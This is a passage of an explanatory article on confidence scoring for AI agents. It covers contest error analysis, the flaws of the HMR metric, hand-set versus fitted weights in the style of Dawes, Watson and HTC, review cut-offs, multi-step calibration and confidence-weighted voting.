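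The entailment checks missed some wrong answers. For a question about the food Hannibal Lecter is associated with, the reference answer was "Liver with Chianti". The most-confident run answered "fava beans" with a confidence of 100. Its evidence included the full line from the film, which mentions the liver, the beans and the wine. The quotation was real and the claim was true, but the agent copied the wrong part of the quotation into its answer.

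Questions about numbers caused more trouble. On four of the 15 questions that asked "how many" or "how old", passes proposed different numbers, such as 8 and 18, and the system chose a wrong one even though one pass had the right number. If an agent finds only eight of 18 items, it can support each with a passage, and all eight claims will pass an entailment check. The check tests whether each claim is true, but a correct count also requires a complete list.

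On another question, the program chose the wrong answer because its summing rule mistakenly counted a rejected attempt. Two passes had reached different answers, each with a confidence of 100. The pass with the wrong answer had submitted it once before, and the program had computed a confidence of 77.1 and rejected it for lack of evidence. The rule added that 77.1 to the later 100, so the wrong answer won by 177.1 to 100.

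Better searching wouldn't have fixed most of these errors. Another team correctly answered three of the five questions the best run got wrong, using only the passages BITEM had found.

### Two repairs

After the contest, the team wrote two new rules that use only what the agent had already recorded, so neither needs another search or model call.

The first rule uses a single pass. It gives an answer a confidence of 100 if the longest stretch of reasoning the model wrote in one turn is shorter than the median for all the questions, and 0 otherwise. HMR rose from 0.2719 to 0.6639 with no change in the number of right answers. Used alone, the length of the longest turn had an AUROC of 0.707 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.586 for the number of tool calls and 0.559 for the number of distinct searches. This agrees with the studies in which wrong answers followed longer reasoning.

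The second rule compares the passes. Each pass votes for the last answer it submitted, and the answer with the most votes wins. A pass that adopted an earlier pass's answer gets 0.35 of a vote. The confidence is 100 if at least two passes reached the winning answer independently, and 50 if at least two passes proposed answers without such agreement. If only one pass proposed an answer, the confidence is 0. This rule got 60 answers right and had an HMR of 0.6985, which would have placed ninth out of 25. The rule takes almost no compute, but running four passes takes about four times as much compute as running one.

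Part of the gain in accuracy came from removing a format check. On three questions, that check had replaced a correct answer with a refusal.

The evidence for both repairs is limited. The team designed them after studying the errors on the same 64 questions, and says they need testing on new ones. The organisers never judged the three new, unofficial runs. Most of the 192 answers in those runs matched ones that had official labels, but the team labelled 15 by hand, including one that combined the liver, the beans and the wine.

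The test also included only six wrong answers, alongside 58 right ones. With so few errors, an uninformative signal will have an AUROC between about 0.26 and 0.74 in 95% of tests. Both the original score (0.463) and its replacement (0.707) fall within that range. The first rule gave a confidence of 0 to five of the six wrong answers, but it also gave 0 to almost half of all answers. A random selection of that many answers would include at least five of the six wrong ones about one time in twelve.

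The first rule also can't score an answer in isolation, because it needs the median of a whole batch. To use it on live questions, a developer would have to set a threshold from past runs.

### What HMR rewards

The first rule gave 31 answers a confidence of 0. Read as a probability, that score means an answer is certainly wrong, but 26 of the 31 (84%) were right. HMR nevertheless treats the rule as a great improvement.

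This is because HMR averages over right and wrong answers separately. With 58 right answers and six wrong ones, each wrong answer counts nearly ten times as much as each right one. When the two components are similar, lowering the confidence of nine right answers reduces HMR about as much as lowering the confidence of one wrong answer raises it. HMR also doesn't reward a well-judged confidence of 0.80. A system that can rank its answers scores highest by giving 100 to those above a cutoff and 0 to the rest.

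The Brier score leads to the opposite verdict. The table compares four ways of scoring a set of 64 answers with 58 right:

| Confidence score | HMR (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.906 for every answer (the base rate) | 0.17 | 0.085 |
| 0.50 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| BITEM's official single pass | 0.27 | at most 0.25 |
| BITEM's longest-turn rule | 0.66 | 0.42 |

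The limit for the official run follows from its published means, because the square of an error between 0 and 1 is never larger than the error. The repair that more than doubled HMR therefore made the scores much worse as probabilities. A constant score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has the lowest HMR of the four.

The rule can still help decide which answers to review. Someone who reviewed the 31 answers scored 0 would have caught five of the six errors and could have sent out the other 33 with only one mistake among them. That may be worth the effort where mistakes have serious consequences. But the score only sorts answers into two groups, and a reader who sees "confidence: 0" would take it to mean that the answer is almost certainly wrong, when 26 of those 31 were right.

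Knafou and colleagues raise a different objection, that HMR ignores accuracy. A system that gave every answer a confidence of 50 would have an HMR of exactly 0.5, as long as it got at least one answer right and one wrong. That is higher than the 0.4915 of their best official run. A system that answered every question wrongly with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect 1. Six of the 12 runs ranked above their best one answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly.

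The team proposes multiplying HMR by accuracy and calls the result accHMR. This correctly gives 0 to the system that is always wrong. The team's best official run rises from 13th to 7th with an accHMR of 0.4531, and the rule based on independent agreement would come 5th with 0.6549. The team benefits from the change it recommends, but its argument for the change is sound.

The correction is only partial. If BITEM had attached a confidence of 50 to every answer in its best official run, its accHMR would have been 0.461, still higher than with the scores it computed. Multiplying by accuracy doesn't remove the reward for extreme scores either. The team also suggests including questions that the documents can't answer, which may help more, because an agent that searched and found nothing would then have grounds for low confidence.

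### A shared weakness and its limits

Both composites gave wrong answers high scores, averaging 0.82 for *HILL* and 0.84 for BITEM's single pass. The HMR formula, applied to the published means, gives *HILL* about 0.29, close to BITEM's 0.27. At the common cut-off of 0.80, a wrong answer with an average score would skip review in either system.

*HILL* mostly collects a model's opinions of its own answer, while BITEM counts passages that passed an entailment check, so their similar results probably don't come from one bad choice of feature. Much of each score depends on something that right and wrong answers can have equally, such as a favourable self-assessment or many true claims. In both systems, a single simple signal also looked more useful than the full formula, although the BITEM team found theirs only after examining the errors.

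*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) examines a third hand-built score, which had a similar problem. The system uses hedging phrases in a draft answer to decide whether the question needs a more thorough search. The score's ECE of 0.107 seems tolerable, but its AUROC was 0.478, so it was no better than chance at identifying the questions that needed a more thorough search. A method that used only the question achieved about 35% of the possible improvement, compared with 10% for the hedging score. The correctness label was whether the simpler search had been sufficient, so the result doesn't directly measure how well hedging predicts wrong answers.

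These cases can't show how composite scores perform in general, because few makers publish a test and those who do may differ from the rest. None of the three resembles the constructed formula S, which has not been tested as a whole. BITEM's result comes from one agent and one kind of question. Knafou and colleagues report how their runs ranked against other teams' but not how those teams computed confidence. The organisers' overview is due to appear in the proceedings of the NTCIR-19 conference (Tokyo, 8 to 10 December 2026).

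A larger test could settle whether BITEM's signals carry information. For an agent that is wrong 9% of the time, about 200 new questions would yield 18 errors, enough to detect an AUROC of 0.70 four times out of five. Detecting an AUROC of 0.60 would take nearly 800 questions. The team also suggests fitting a formula to the recorded signals on a separate set of questions instead of writing more rules by hand.

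## Hand-set weights against weights fitted to outcomes

*HILL* and BITEM both gave high scores to wrong answers, and repairing such a formula requires knowing the cause. The features may carry no information about correctness, or badly chosen weights may obscure the information they do carry. Alternatively, the score may rank answers well but have values that weren't set using outcomes, in which case recalibration is enough. Fitting the weights to labelled answers corrects bad weights and bases the scores on outcomes, but it can't add information that the features lack.

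### The defence of rough weights

The best defence of hand-set weights comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argues that formulas can predict surprisingly well even when their weights aren't fitted to the outcome. He calls these formulas "improper". A designer may choose the weights by intuition, make them all equal or even draw them at random.

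In one comparison, the task was to predict the grades of 90 first-year graduate students in psychology from ten measures, such as test scores, college grades and peer ratings. In another, it was to predict whether 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis, using eleven scores from a personality test. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none.

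| Way of predicting | Students' grades | Patients' diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges (average) | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Random weights with the right signs (average) | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Fitted weights, on held-out cases | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Fitted weights, on the cases used for fitting | 0.69 | 0.46 |

For the students, equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones. There were only nine students per measure, so the fitted weights partly reflected patterns peculiar to those 90 people, and the correlation of their predictions with the outcome fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on held-out cases. For the patients, with 78 cases per score, fitted weights were clearly better. Dawes puts the point at which fitted weights start to do better at about 15 to 20 cases per measure.

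Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why equal weights lose so little. The argument assumes standardised features, meaning that someone has subtracted each feature's average and divided by its standard deviation, so that all of them vary by the same amount. If a feature's best weight is β and the formula uses a instead, the formula explains less of the variation in the outcome by

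(β − a)²

An error of 0.1 in a weight therefore reduces the share of variation explained by only 0.01, or one percentage point. If the features are uncorrelated, the total loss is the sum of the losses for each weight. Suppose each best weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the formula uses 0.5 for all of them. The average loss is then 1/48 per feature, or about two percentage points. (Wainer's paper gives 1/96, apparently because the calculation omits a division by the width of the interval.) With two features, the best weights would explain 54% of the variation on average, compared with 50% for equal weights.

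Equal weights also have the advantage of staying the same from sample to sample, whereas fitted weights are estimates and vary. This calculation leaves that advantage out. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a blog post on a later paper in this tradition, calls equal-weight formulas "extreme regularizers". Regularisation means constraining fitted weights so that they don't follow the noise in a small sample. On this view, hand-set and fitted weights are two ends of a scale, and how much to constrain the weights depends on how many labels a developer has.

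### Sizes and signs

The defence holds only if every feature is related to the outcome and the designer knows the direction of each relation. Wainer advises leaving out any feature whose direction is uncertain. The features must also be on a common scale and should not be negatively correlated with one another.

The constructed formula S shows how much more signs matter than sizes. For uncorrelated, standardised features, two sets of weights w and v give scores with a correlation of

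ρ = Σwᵢvᵢ / √(Σwᵢ² · Σvᵢ²)

If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs of answers that both formulas put in the same order is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. S has weights of 0.30 for length, 0.30 for references, 0.20 for format and 0.20 for keywords. Changing them has these effects:

| Change to S | Correlation with S | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All four weights become 0.25 | 0.98 | 94% |
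| The weights of 0.30 and 0.20 trade places | 0.92 | 87% |
| Length gets −0.30 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Length and references both get −0.30 | −0.38 | 37% |

Two unrelated scores would agree on the order of 50% of answer pairs. Changing the weight on references from 0.30 to 0.25 makes very little difference to the ranking. Giving a single weight the wrong sign removes most of the agreement, and if that weight is on length, it always reverses the order of two answers that differ only in length.

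This defence fails for many agent scores because their designers don't know which direction each feature should count. An admissions committee can be fairly sure that students with better college grades will do better later. The designer of S can't be that sure about length, which counts against an answer on some tasks and means little on others. BITEM's count of verified passages may also have had the wrong sign. Dawes says people are good at choosing measures and knowing their direction but bad at combining them, whereas the hard part with the surface features of an agent's answer is choosing the direction.

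The formula S also breaks the condition about scale, because features that all lie between 0 and 1 can still vary by different amounts. If 99% of answers pass the format check, its standard deviation is only about 0.10, so its weight of 0.20 moves scores much less than the same weight on keywords. A team can standardise the features early, since this requires past answers but no labels. The result still needs checking, because a failed format check would then lie about ten standard deviations below the average and outweigh every other feature.

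Even a formula that meets all the conditions would not produce probabilities. Dawes measures success by correlation, arguing that most social decisions are comparative, such as choosing the best applicants. That argument applies to a review queue, where items are ranked against each other, but not to a fixed cut-off, which needs recalibrated scores however good the weights are.

### Letting labelled answers set the weights

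IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in 2011, was an early system with a confidence score fitted on a large scale. Watson generated hundreds of candidate answers to a question and ran many separate programs to score the evidence for each candidate. For example, programs checked whether a passage supported the candidate or whether the candidate was the kind of thing the question asked for. Watson buzzed in only if its confidence in the best candidate exceeded a threshold.

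Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (2012), describe how Watson combined the evidence. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)))

The labels determine the weights w and the constant b. Watson's training set had about 25,000 past questions and 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer, each with 550 features. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but regularised logistic regression consistently did better.

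Gondek and colleagues considered it difficult, perhaps impossible, to combine so many scores well by hand. Automatic fitting also suited the way they worked, since they ran more than 7,000 experiments and the system learned new weights whenever someone added or changed a scoring program. They could fit the weights automatically because *Jeopardy!* questions come with an answer key.

Watson's designers also used missing values, which hand-written formulas treat as a pass or a failure. They paired each feature with a second one that recorded whether its value was missing, and fitted a weight to that too. This raised the share of questions answered correctly by 2.4 percentage points. Different kinds of question, such as puzzles and requests for a date, had their own weights. The baseline in these tests was also a fitted model, so they don't measure the gain over hand-set weights.

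UQLM, a newer toolkit, stays closer to Dawes's approach by fixing the sign of every weight in advance. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, combine several confidence scores in a weighted average. Some scores come from asking a model the same question again and comparing the answers, some from the probabilities of its words, and some from asking a model to judge the answer. A developer supplies graded answers, and the toolkit searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC. The weights must be zero or more and add up to 1, so the graded answers determine only their sizes.

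They tested the toolkit on six sets of 1,000 questions with two old models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. For Gemini's answers, the tuned average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six sets. They also compared F1 scores, tuning the weights and cut-off together. The average beat the best single score on one set (0.62 against 0.58 on school maths problems), tied on two and lost on three by 0.01 to 0.04. This comparison somewhat favours the single scores, because the best one for each set is known only afterwards, and their ranking varied a lot between sets.

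Bouchard and Chauhan also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, but most of the individual scores did better than the combination. They don't explain why, and the result is surprising given Watson's success. Their main experiments compare the tuned average with its parts but not with a plain average, so tuning on labels may have added little over equal weights.

### Forty-eight features of a trajectory

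The most thorough test of a fitted score for agents is Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which Zhang and colleagues developed at Salesforce. Its 48 features describe the whole run instead of the final answer:

| Group | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | Rise or fall in token probability from the first step to the last |
| First and last steps | 14 | Average token probability in the last step |
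| Stability | 10 | How much probabilities vary within a step, averaged over steps |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, and average number of tokens per step |

A logistic regression turns these features into a confidence score. One version keeps all 48 and penalises large weights. The other uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer features. The researchers tested both on eight benchmarks with 165 to 500 runs each, and scored only runs held out of the fitting.

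The table compares the smaller version with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability of its last step, which involves no fitting. SimpleQA contains factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions (used here without their multiple-choice options), and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many fields.

| Benchmark | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
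|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last-step probability | 0.101 | 0.186 | 0.699 |
| | HTC | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last-step probability | 0.424 | 0.413 | 0.614 |
| | HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last-step probability | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
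| | HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, HTC improved both calibration and ranking. The last-step probability, which needs no labels, had an AUROC of 0.699 and achieved nearly half of HTC's gain over stated confidence. The rest came from the combination of more features and fitted weights, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

The much larger drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam, from 0.656 to 0.031, comes mostly from learning the base rate. A Brier score of 0.090 with such a small calibration error implies that about one run in ten succeeded. A constant score of 0.10 would then also have a Brier score of 0.090 (0.1 × 0.9), and its ECE would be about zero. The agent's stated confidence must have averaged roughly 0.75, and a few dozen labelled runs could have corrected most of that error without using any features.

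The recalibration method that the study used for comparison couldn't make this correction because it relied on temperature scaling, which can pull a score of 0.90 towards 0.50 but never below it. With a success rate of 10%, that leaves an ECE of at least 0.40, and the study reports 0.433 and 0.436. Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison because it adds a constant that can move scores below 0.50.

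The remaining gain on Humanity's Last Exam is in AUROC, which rises from 0.614 to 0.644. With about 50 successes among 500 runs, each figure is uncertain by almost 0.09 in either direction, so the gain could be due to chance. The AUROC gains of about 0.10 on SimpleQA and 0.11 on GPQA are better evidence that the fitted score carries information that the stated score lacks.

### How many labels the fitting took

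By Dawes's rule, fitted weights for 48 features need 720 to 960 labelled runs before they can be expected to beat equal weights. Zhang and colleagues had at most 500 per benchmark, but regularisation made up for much of the shortfall. The version that dropped features had a lower ECE than the full version on all eight benchmarks and a higher AUROC on seven. It kept about 23 features on GPQA, eight on Humanity's Last Exam and five on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants.

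More flexible methods needed more data. On SimpleQA, with training sets of 100 to 400 runs, neural networks and other learned models had higher average errors and much more variable results than HTC. A team with a few hundred labelled runs therefore has little reason to fit anything more complicated than a regularised weighted sum.

The best weights differed from task to task. On GPQA, the important features came mostly from the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA they were spread over several groups. This is a problem for any formula that applies one set of hand-chosen weights to every task.

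The study also fitted a score to the five structural features alone. These are counts of steps and tokens, the closest of its features to the surface features in a hand-written composite. On 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, they reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Both figures are inflated because success rates differed widely between the benchmarks, and a score can do well by reflecting which benchmark a run came from. The full version's AUROC was below 0.843 on every individual benchmark. Still, simple counts achieved much of the full version's performance when their signs and weights were fitted to labels.

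### Better features under the same fitting

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested HTC outside Salesforce. They refitted it for three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks, and got the correctness labels by running the code. AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800.

Their comparison is useful for separating features from weights, because every score in it learned from the same labelled runs. These are the average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and task:

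| What the fitted score used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Overall token probability | 0.55 |
| HTC's 48 features | 0.70 |
| The model's internal state when it chose its actions | 0.76 |

The internal state consists of the numbers the network computes while producing its output. Reading it requires access to the model itself, which users of commercial models don't have. Mammen and colleagues proposed this method, so they had an interest in it performing well. But its lead over HTC is fairly consistent, with a higher AUROC in eight of the nine combinations.

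A score calibrated by fitting to outcomes can still fail to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. For DeepSeek-Coder on command-line tasks, the calibrated token probability had an ECE of 0.006, so it closely matched observed accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.482 was no better than chance.

### New tasks and new models

If developers could reuse a fitted score on tasks without labels, they would avoid much of the work of labelling. Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. The bracketed figures in the table are for a score fitted on the target benchmark itself.

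| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | MATH500 | 0.748 (0.048) | 0.698 (0.816) |

The score lost nothing when moved between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which both ask for facts that an agent can look up. When the researchers moved it from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked runs as well as before but was poorly calibrated, because it still reflected the success rate of the easier exam. A score moved from Humanity's Last Exam to MATH500, a set of competition problems that the agent mostly solved, had the opposite problem. It predicted failure and was wrong by 75 percentage points on average.

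A wrong success rate is the easiest of these errors to fix. A developer can keep the fitted weights, label a small sample of the new tasks and change only the constant b. For rare kinds of question, Watson's designers similarly passed the general score into a second, specialised model as one of its features, so the small training set was needed only to adjust the general weights. Neither method helps much when the ranking has degraded, as it did between SimpleQA and GPQA.

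Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general score to seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. They suggest that it could serve as a universal reliability layer for agents. On GAIA, it had the best ECE, at 0.118 against 0.142 for a score fitted on GAIA itself, but its Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.647 against 0.686) were worse. Giving every task a confidence of 0.50 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than the general score's.

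Replacing the model happens more often than changing the task, but there is less evidence about its effects. HTC improved on the unfitted scores for each of six models on SimpleQA, but the researchers fitted it separately for each model. They transferred scores between benchmarks but not between models.

A confidence score fitted to one model's runs will probably be less accurate for another model. Models differ in how they spread probability over words, so the same feature value can mean different things, and they also differ in how often they succeed. On the database tasks in Mammen and colleagues' study, one model solved 71% and another 50%. If their runs had similar features, a score fitted to the stronger model would overstate the weaker one's chances by about 21 percentage points. After an upgrade, a score fitted to a model that got 10% on Humanity's Last Exam would be far too low for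 a newer model that answers many more of the questions correctly. Some providers don't release token probabilities, so after a switch to one of their models the program may be unable to compute most of HTC's features.

The scores from a hand-written formula can also shift when the model changes. With either kind of score, it is safer to keep a fixed set of tasks with reference answers or tests, run the new model on them, and fit or check the score again. The reference answers can be reused, but the new model's answers need new correctness labels. If only people can grade the work, they have to do so again for every new model.

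### When hand-set weights are reasonable

Hand-set weights make sense when a team has few labels, can justify the sign of every feature's weight and needs only a ranking. Dawes also recommends them when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's long-term professional fulfilment. Open-ended research reports come close to this. In such cases, equal weights on standardised features are a better default than individually chosen weights, because the designer doesn't know enough to justify the differences between them.

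For a short formula, fitted weights need few labels to do better than hand-set ones. By Dawes's rule, the four features in S need 60 to 80 labelled answers. Watson's designers used a looser guide of one feature for every ten training questions, which would mean 40. An agent that is rarely wrong needs more. Until there are enough labels, a compromise is to start from the hand-set weights and penalise the fitting procedure for moving away from them, so that the labels change a weight only when the evidence is strong.

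None of these studies compares hand-set weights with weights fitted to labels on the same surface features and the same held-out tasks. Watson and HTC used different features from those in most hand-written composites, and Dawes's data came from students and patients, who are very different from agents. A developer with 500 labelled answers could run this test in an afternoon, comparing the hand-weighted score, the same score after Platt scaling, an equal-weight score that keeps the designer's signs, and a logistic regression on the same features.

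If the recalibrated hand-weighted score did as well as the regression, the formula needed only to be calibrated against outcomes. If the regression ranked answers better, the developer could use the fitted weights to see which hand-set weights had the wrong sign or size. If every version had an AUROC near 0.50, a weighted sum of those features would probably not help, and the developer would need to measure other features.

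## What happens when decisions depend on the score

An untested score of 0.85 is harmless if nobody reads it, but it can do harm once somebody acts on it, for example by skipping a review or giving one model's answer more weight than another's.

### Accepting an answer without review

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company 10 if it goes out, while a human review costs 1 and catches every error. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it without review costs 10(1 − p) on average. This is less than the cost of a review only if p is above 0.90, so the company should set its cut-off there. In general, the cut-off is

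1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong answer)

Lin and colleagues trace such cut-offs to Chow's 1970 rule, which assumes calibrated scores. If answers scored 0.90 are right only 60% of the time, accepting one brings an average loss of 4, compared with 1 for a review. Errors of that size are realistic. Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents whose predicted success rates were at least double their actual rates.

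Whether the score does harm also depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and its score carries no information, so the cut-off sends a random half of the answers to review. The average cost per answer is then 2.5, compared with 1 for reviewing everything and 4 for reviewing nothing. The score therefore helps a company that would otherwise have checked nothing, though choosing answers to review at random would help just as much. If the agent is right 95% of the time, accepting an answer without review costs only 0.5 on average, so each random review costs 0.5 more than it saves.

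A score that ranks answers well can be useful even if its values are wrong. A developer with labelled answers can try each possible cut-off, add up the costs and keep the cheapest. These are the total costs for the ten answers and two scorers in the earlier example:

| Policy | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Review all ten answers | 10 | 10 |
| Accept the five with the higher score | 25 | 5 |
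| Accept all ten answers | 40 | 40 |

With scorer A, no cut-off costs less than reviewing every answer. Scorer B halves that cost, and would still do so if its two scores were each 0.10 lower, at 0.85 and 0.75. A cut-off of 0.90 would then send every answer to review, but a developer with labelled answers could see that the best cut-off lies between 0.75 and 0.85. As with recalibration, the chosen cut-off needs testing on answers that were not used to choose it.

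One confidence cut-off rarely suits everything an agent does. Lin and colleagues point out that opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, while sending an email to the wrong person may not be. If a mistake is twice as bad as a review, the cut-off is 0.50. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.99, which is very hard to check because a developer would need about 300 accepted answers without a single error to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% are wrong.

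### Confidence over many steps

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying an agent's confidence scores for each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds, even when every step's score is calibrated. In their example, a task has two steps, and the same coin toss decides both. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance, so a confidence of 0.50 is calibrated for each step. The product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the scores are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the task always fails.

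The difference comes from the correlation ρ between the steps. If they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

With both probabilities at 0.50, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives 0.50 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

Real agents are less extreme, but their steps are not independent either. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, and counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. They multiplied the success rates of the first 20 steps, which predicted that 49% of runs would complete them without an error, but 62% did. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The predictions were too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

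Multiplying an agent's stated confidence scores across steps can cause a larger error in the other direction. In a separate test, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 on single questions, but multiplying the scores along each chain raised it to between 0.36 and 0.53. Errors seemed to be correlated in only one condition, and only weakly. In that condition, overconfidence on the single questions accounted for 0.468 of the error, about ten times the effect of the correlation.

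One way to avoid the multiplication is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose evaluating these forecasts with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its run and computes ordinary ECE over the pairs from all runs. If an agent forecasts 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 over three steps and then fails, the run contributes three pairs, each with an outcome of 0. Longer runs contribute more pairs, so they have more influence on the TC-ECE.

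Pooling the steps can hide errors that cancel out. On HotpotQA, where an agent looks up facts, forecasts by Qwen2.5-32B were on average 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. A single recalibration cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at the last steps, when a person deciding whether to stop the agent would most need a reliable number. The researchers therefore recommend also reporting the average signed error at each step.

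They compared the forecasts with a baseline that knows only the step number and has learned from labelled runs how often runs that reach that step succeed:

| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA (up to 6 steps) | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld (up to 50 steps) | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
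| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld (up to 50 steps) | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same HotpotQA questions as Qwen2.5-32B. Its stated confidence predicted correctness significantly better than the step-number baseline, which had an AUROC of 0.495. But the model was overconfident at every step, with a TC-ECE of 0.248, and was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B even though it answered more questions correctly. Across the four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline.

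The baseline's better calibration isn't surprising, because only it had access to labels. Its AUROC on ALFWorld is high because failed runs lasted longer, as in Hathidara's tests. It gives every run at step ten the same number, so it can't be used to choose which of two such runs to stop. The Llama result is still a serious warning. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so someone who trusted them would do worse than someone who ignored them. The long runs used only two small open models, so they are weak evidence about current leading agents.

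On ALFWorld, the two models' stated confidence in their first wrong action of a run averaged 0.86 and 0.84, so a cut-off of 0.80 would usually have let the error through. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. It finished the task in only 10% of them or fewer, mostly because it had used up too many of its steps. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, hypothesizes that a confident mistake can also make the next step look more certain, because the tool returns a misleading result.

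### Votes weighted by confidence

When a program adds up the confidence behind each candidate answer, one model with badly scaled scores can decide every vote. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions independently. Model A is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.99. Models B and C are each right 80% of the time and always give 0.45. B and C add up to only 0.90, so A's answer wins even when both give the opposite answer. The system is therefore right 60% of the time, while a simple majority vote would be right 83% of the time. Replacing each confidence score with the model's actual accuracy would also give 83%.

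Armstrong found a similar problem among 18 models that wrote programs for 144 hard tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Models with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.69. When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time. A vote weighted by stated confidence picked a working program for 13.9% of tasks. When Armstrong multiplied each model's confidence by the ratio of its recent accuracy to its recent stated confidence, the share rose to 27.9%. On an easier set of tasks it rose from 87.9% to 92.3%, and on a third set the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

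These figures compare corrected weights with uncorrected ones, not with a plain vote. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their code was identical apart from line breaks. With uncorrected weights, the top answer was tied on 78.5% of BigCodeBench tasks, so the system was probably choosing between individual models' answers more often than it was counting votes.

The correction also needs labels for every model's answer, including those that aren't selected. When Armstrong supplied a label only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, ECE on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 percentage points.

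Models can also be weighted before the vote, based on their past answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) gives seven models "seed" questions with known answers and weights each model by the probabilities it assigned to the right ones. A model that was confident and wrong loses the most weight. On two multiple-choice exams, this weighting beat both a majority vote and an equal average of the models' probabilities. On one of the exams, the weighted method's rate of confident errors was 1.65, compared with 3.20 for the majority vote.

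Repeated answers from a single model share a confidence scale, and weighting them can help. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) took 512 attempts at each problem, discarded the least confident and weighted the rest by confidence. This beat a plain majority vote in most settings. But the gains can be small and depend on how the model was trained. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three training methods and found that weighting the vote changed accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 percentage points. The model that lost accuracy used only a few confidence values, so its weights carried almost no information. Althoubi found no reliable gain in any of 280 combinations. Even *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, which found that weighting helped, recommends testing it on the intended task before deployment.

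In a debate, agents see one another's answers and revise their own. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier proof about identical agents that give every answer equal weight. For such agents, the expected chance of being right stays the same from round to round, so debate uses more compute than a vote without improving accuracy on average. Giving more weight to confident answers can improve accuracy if right answers tend to come with higher confidence.

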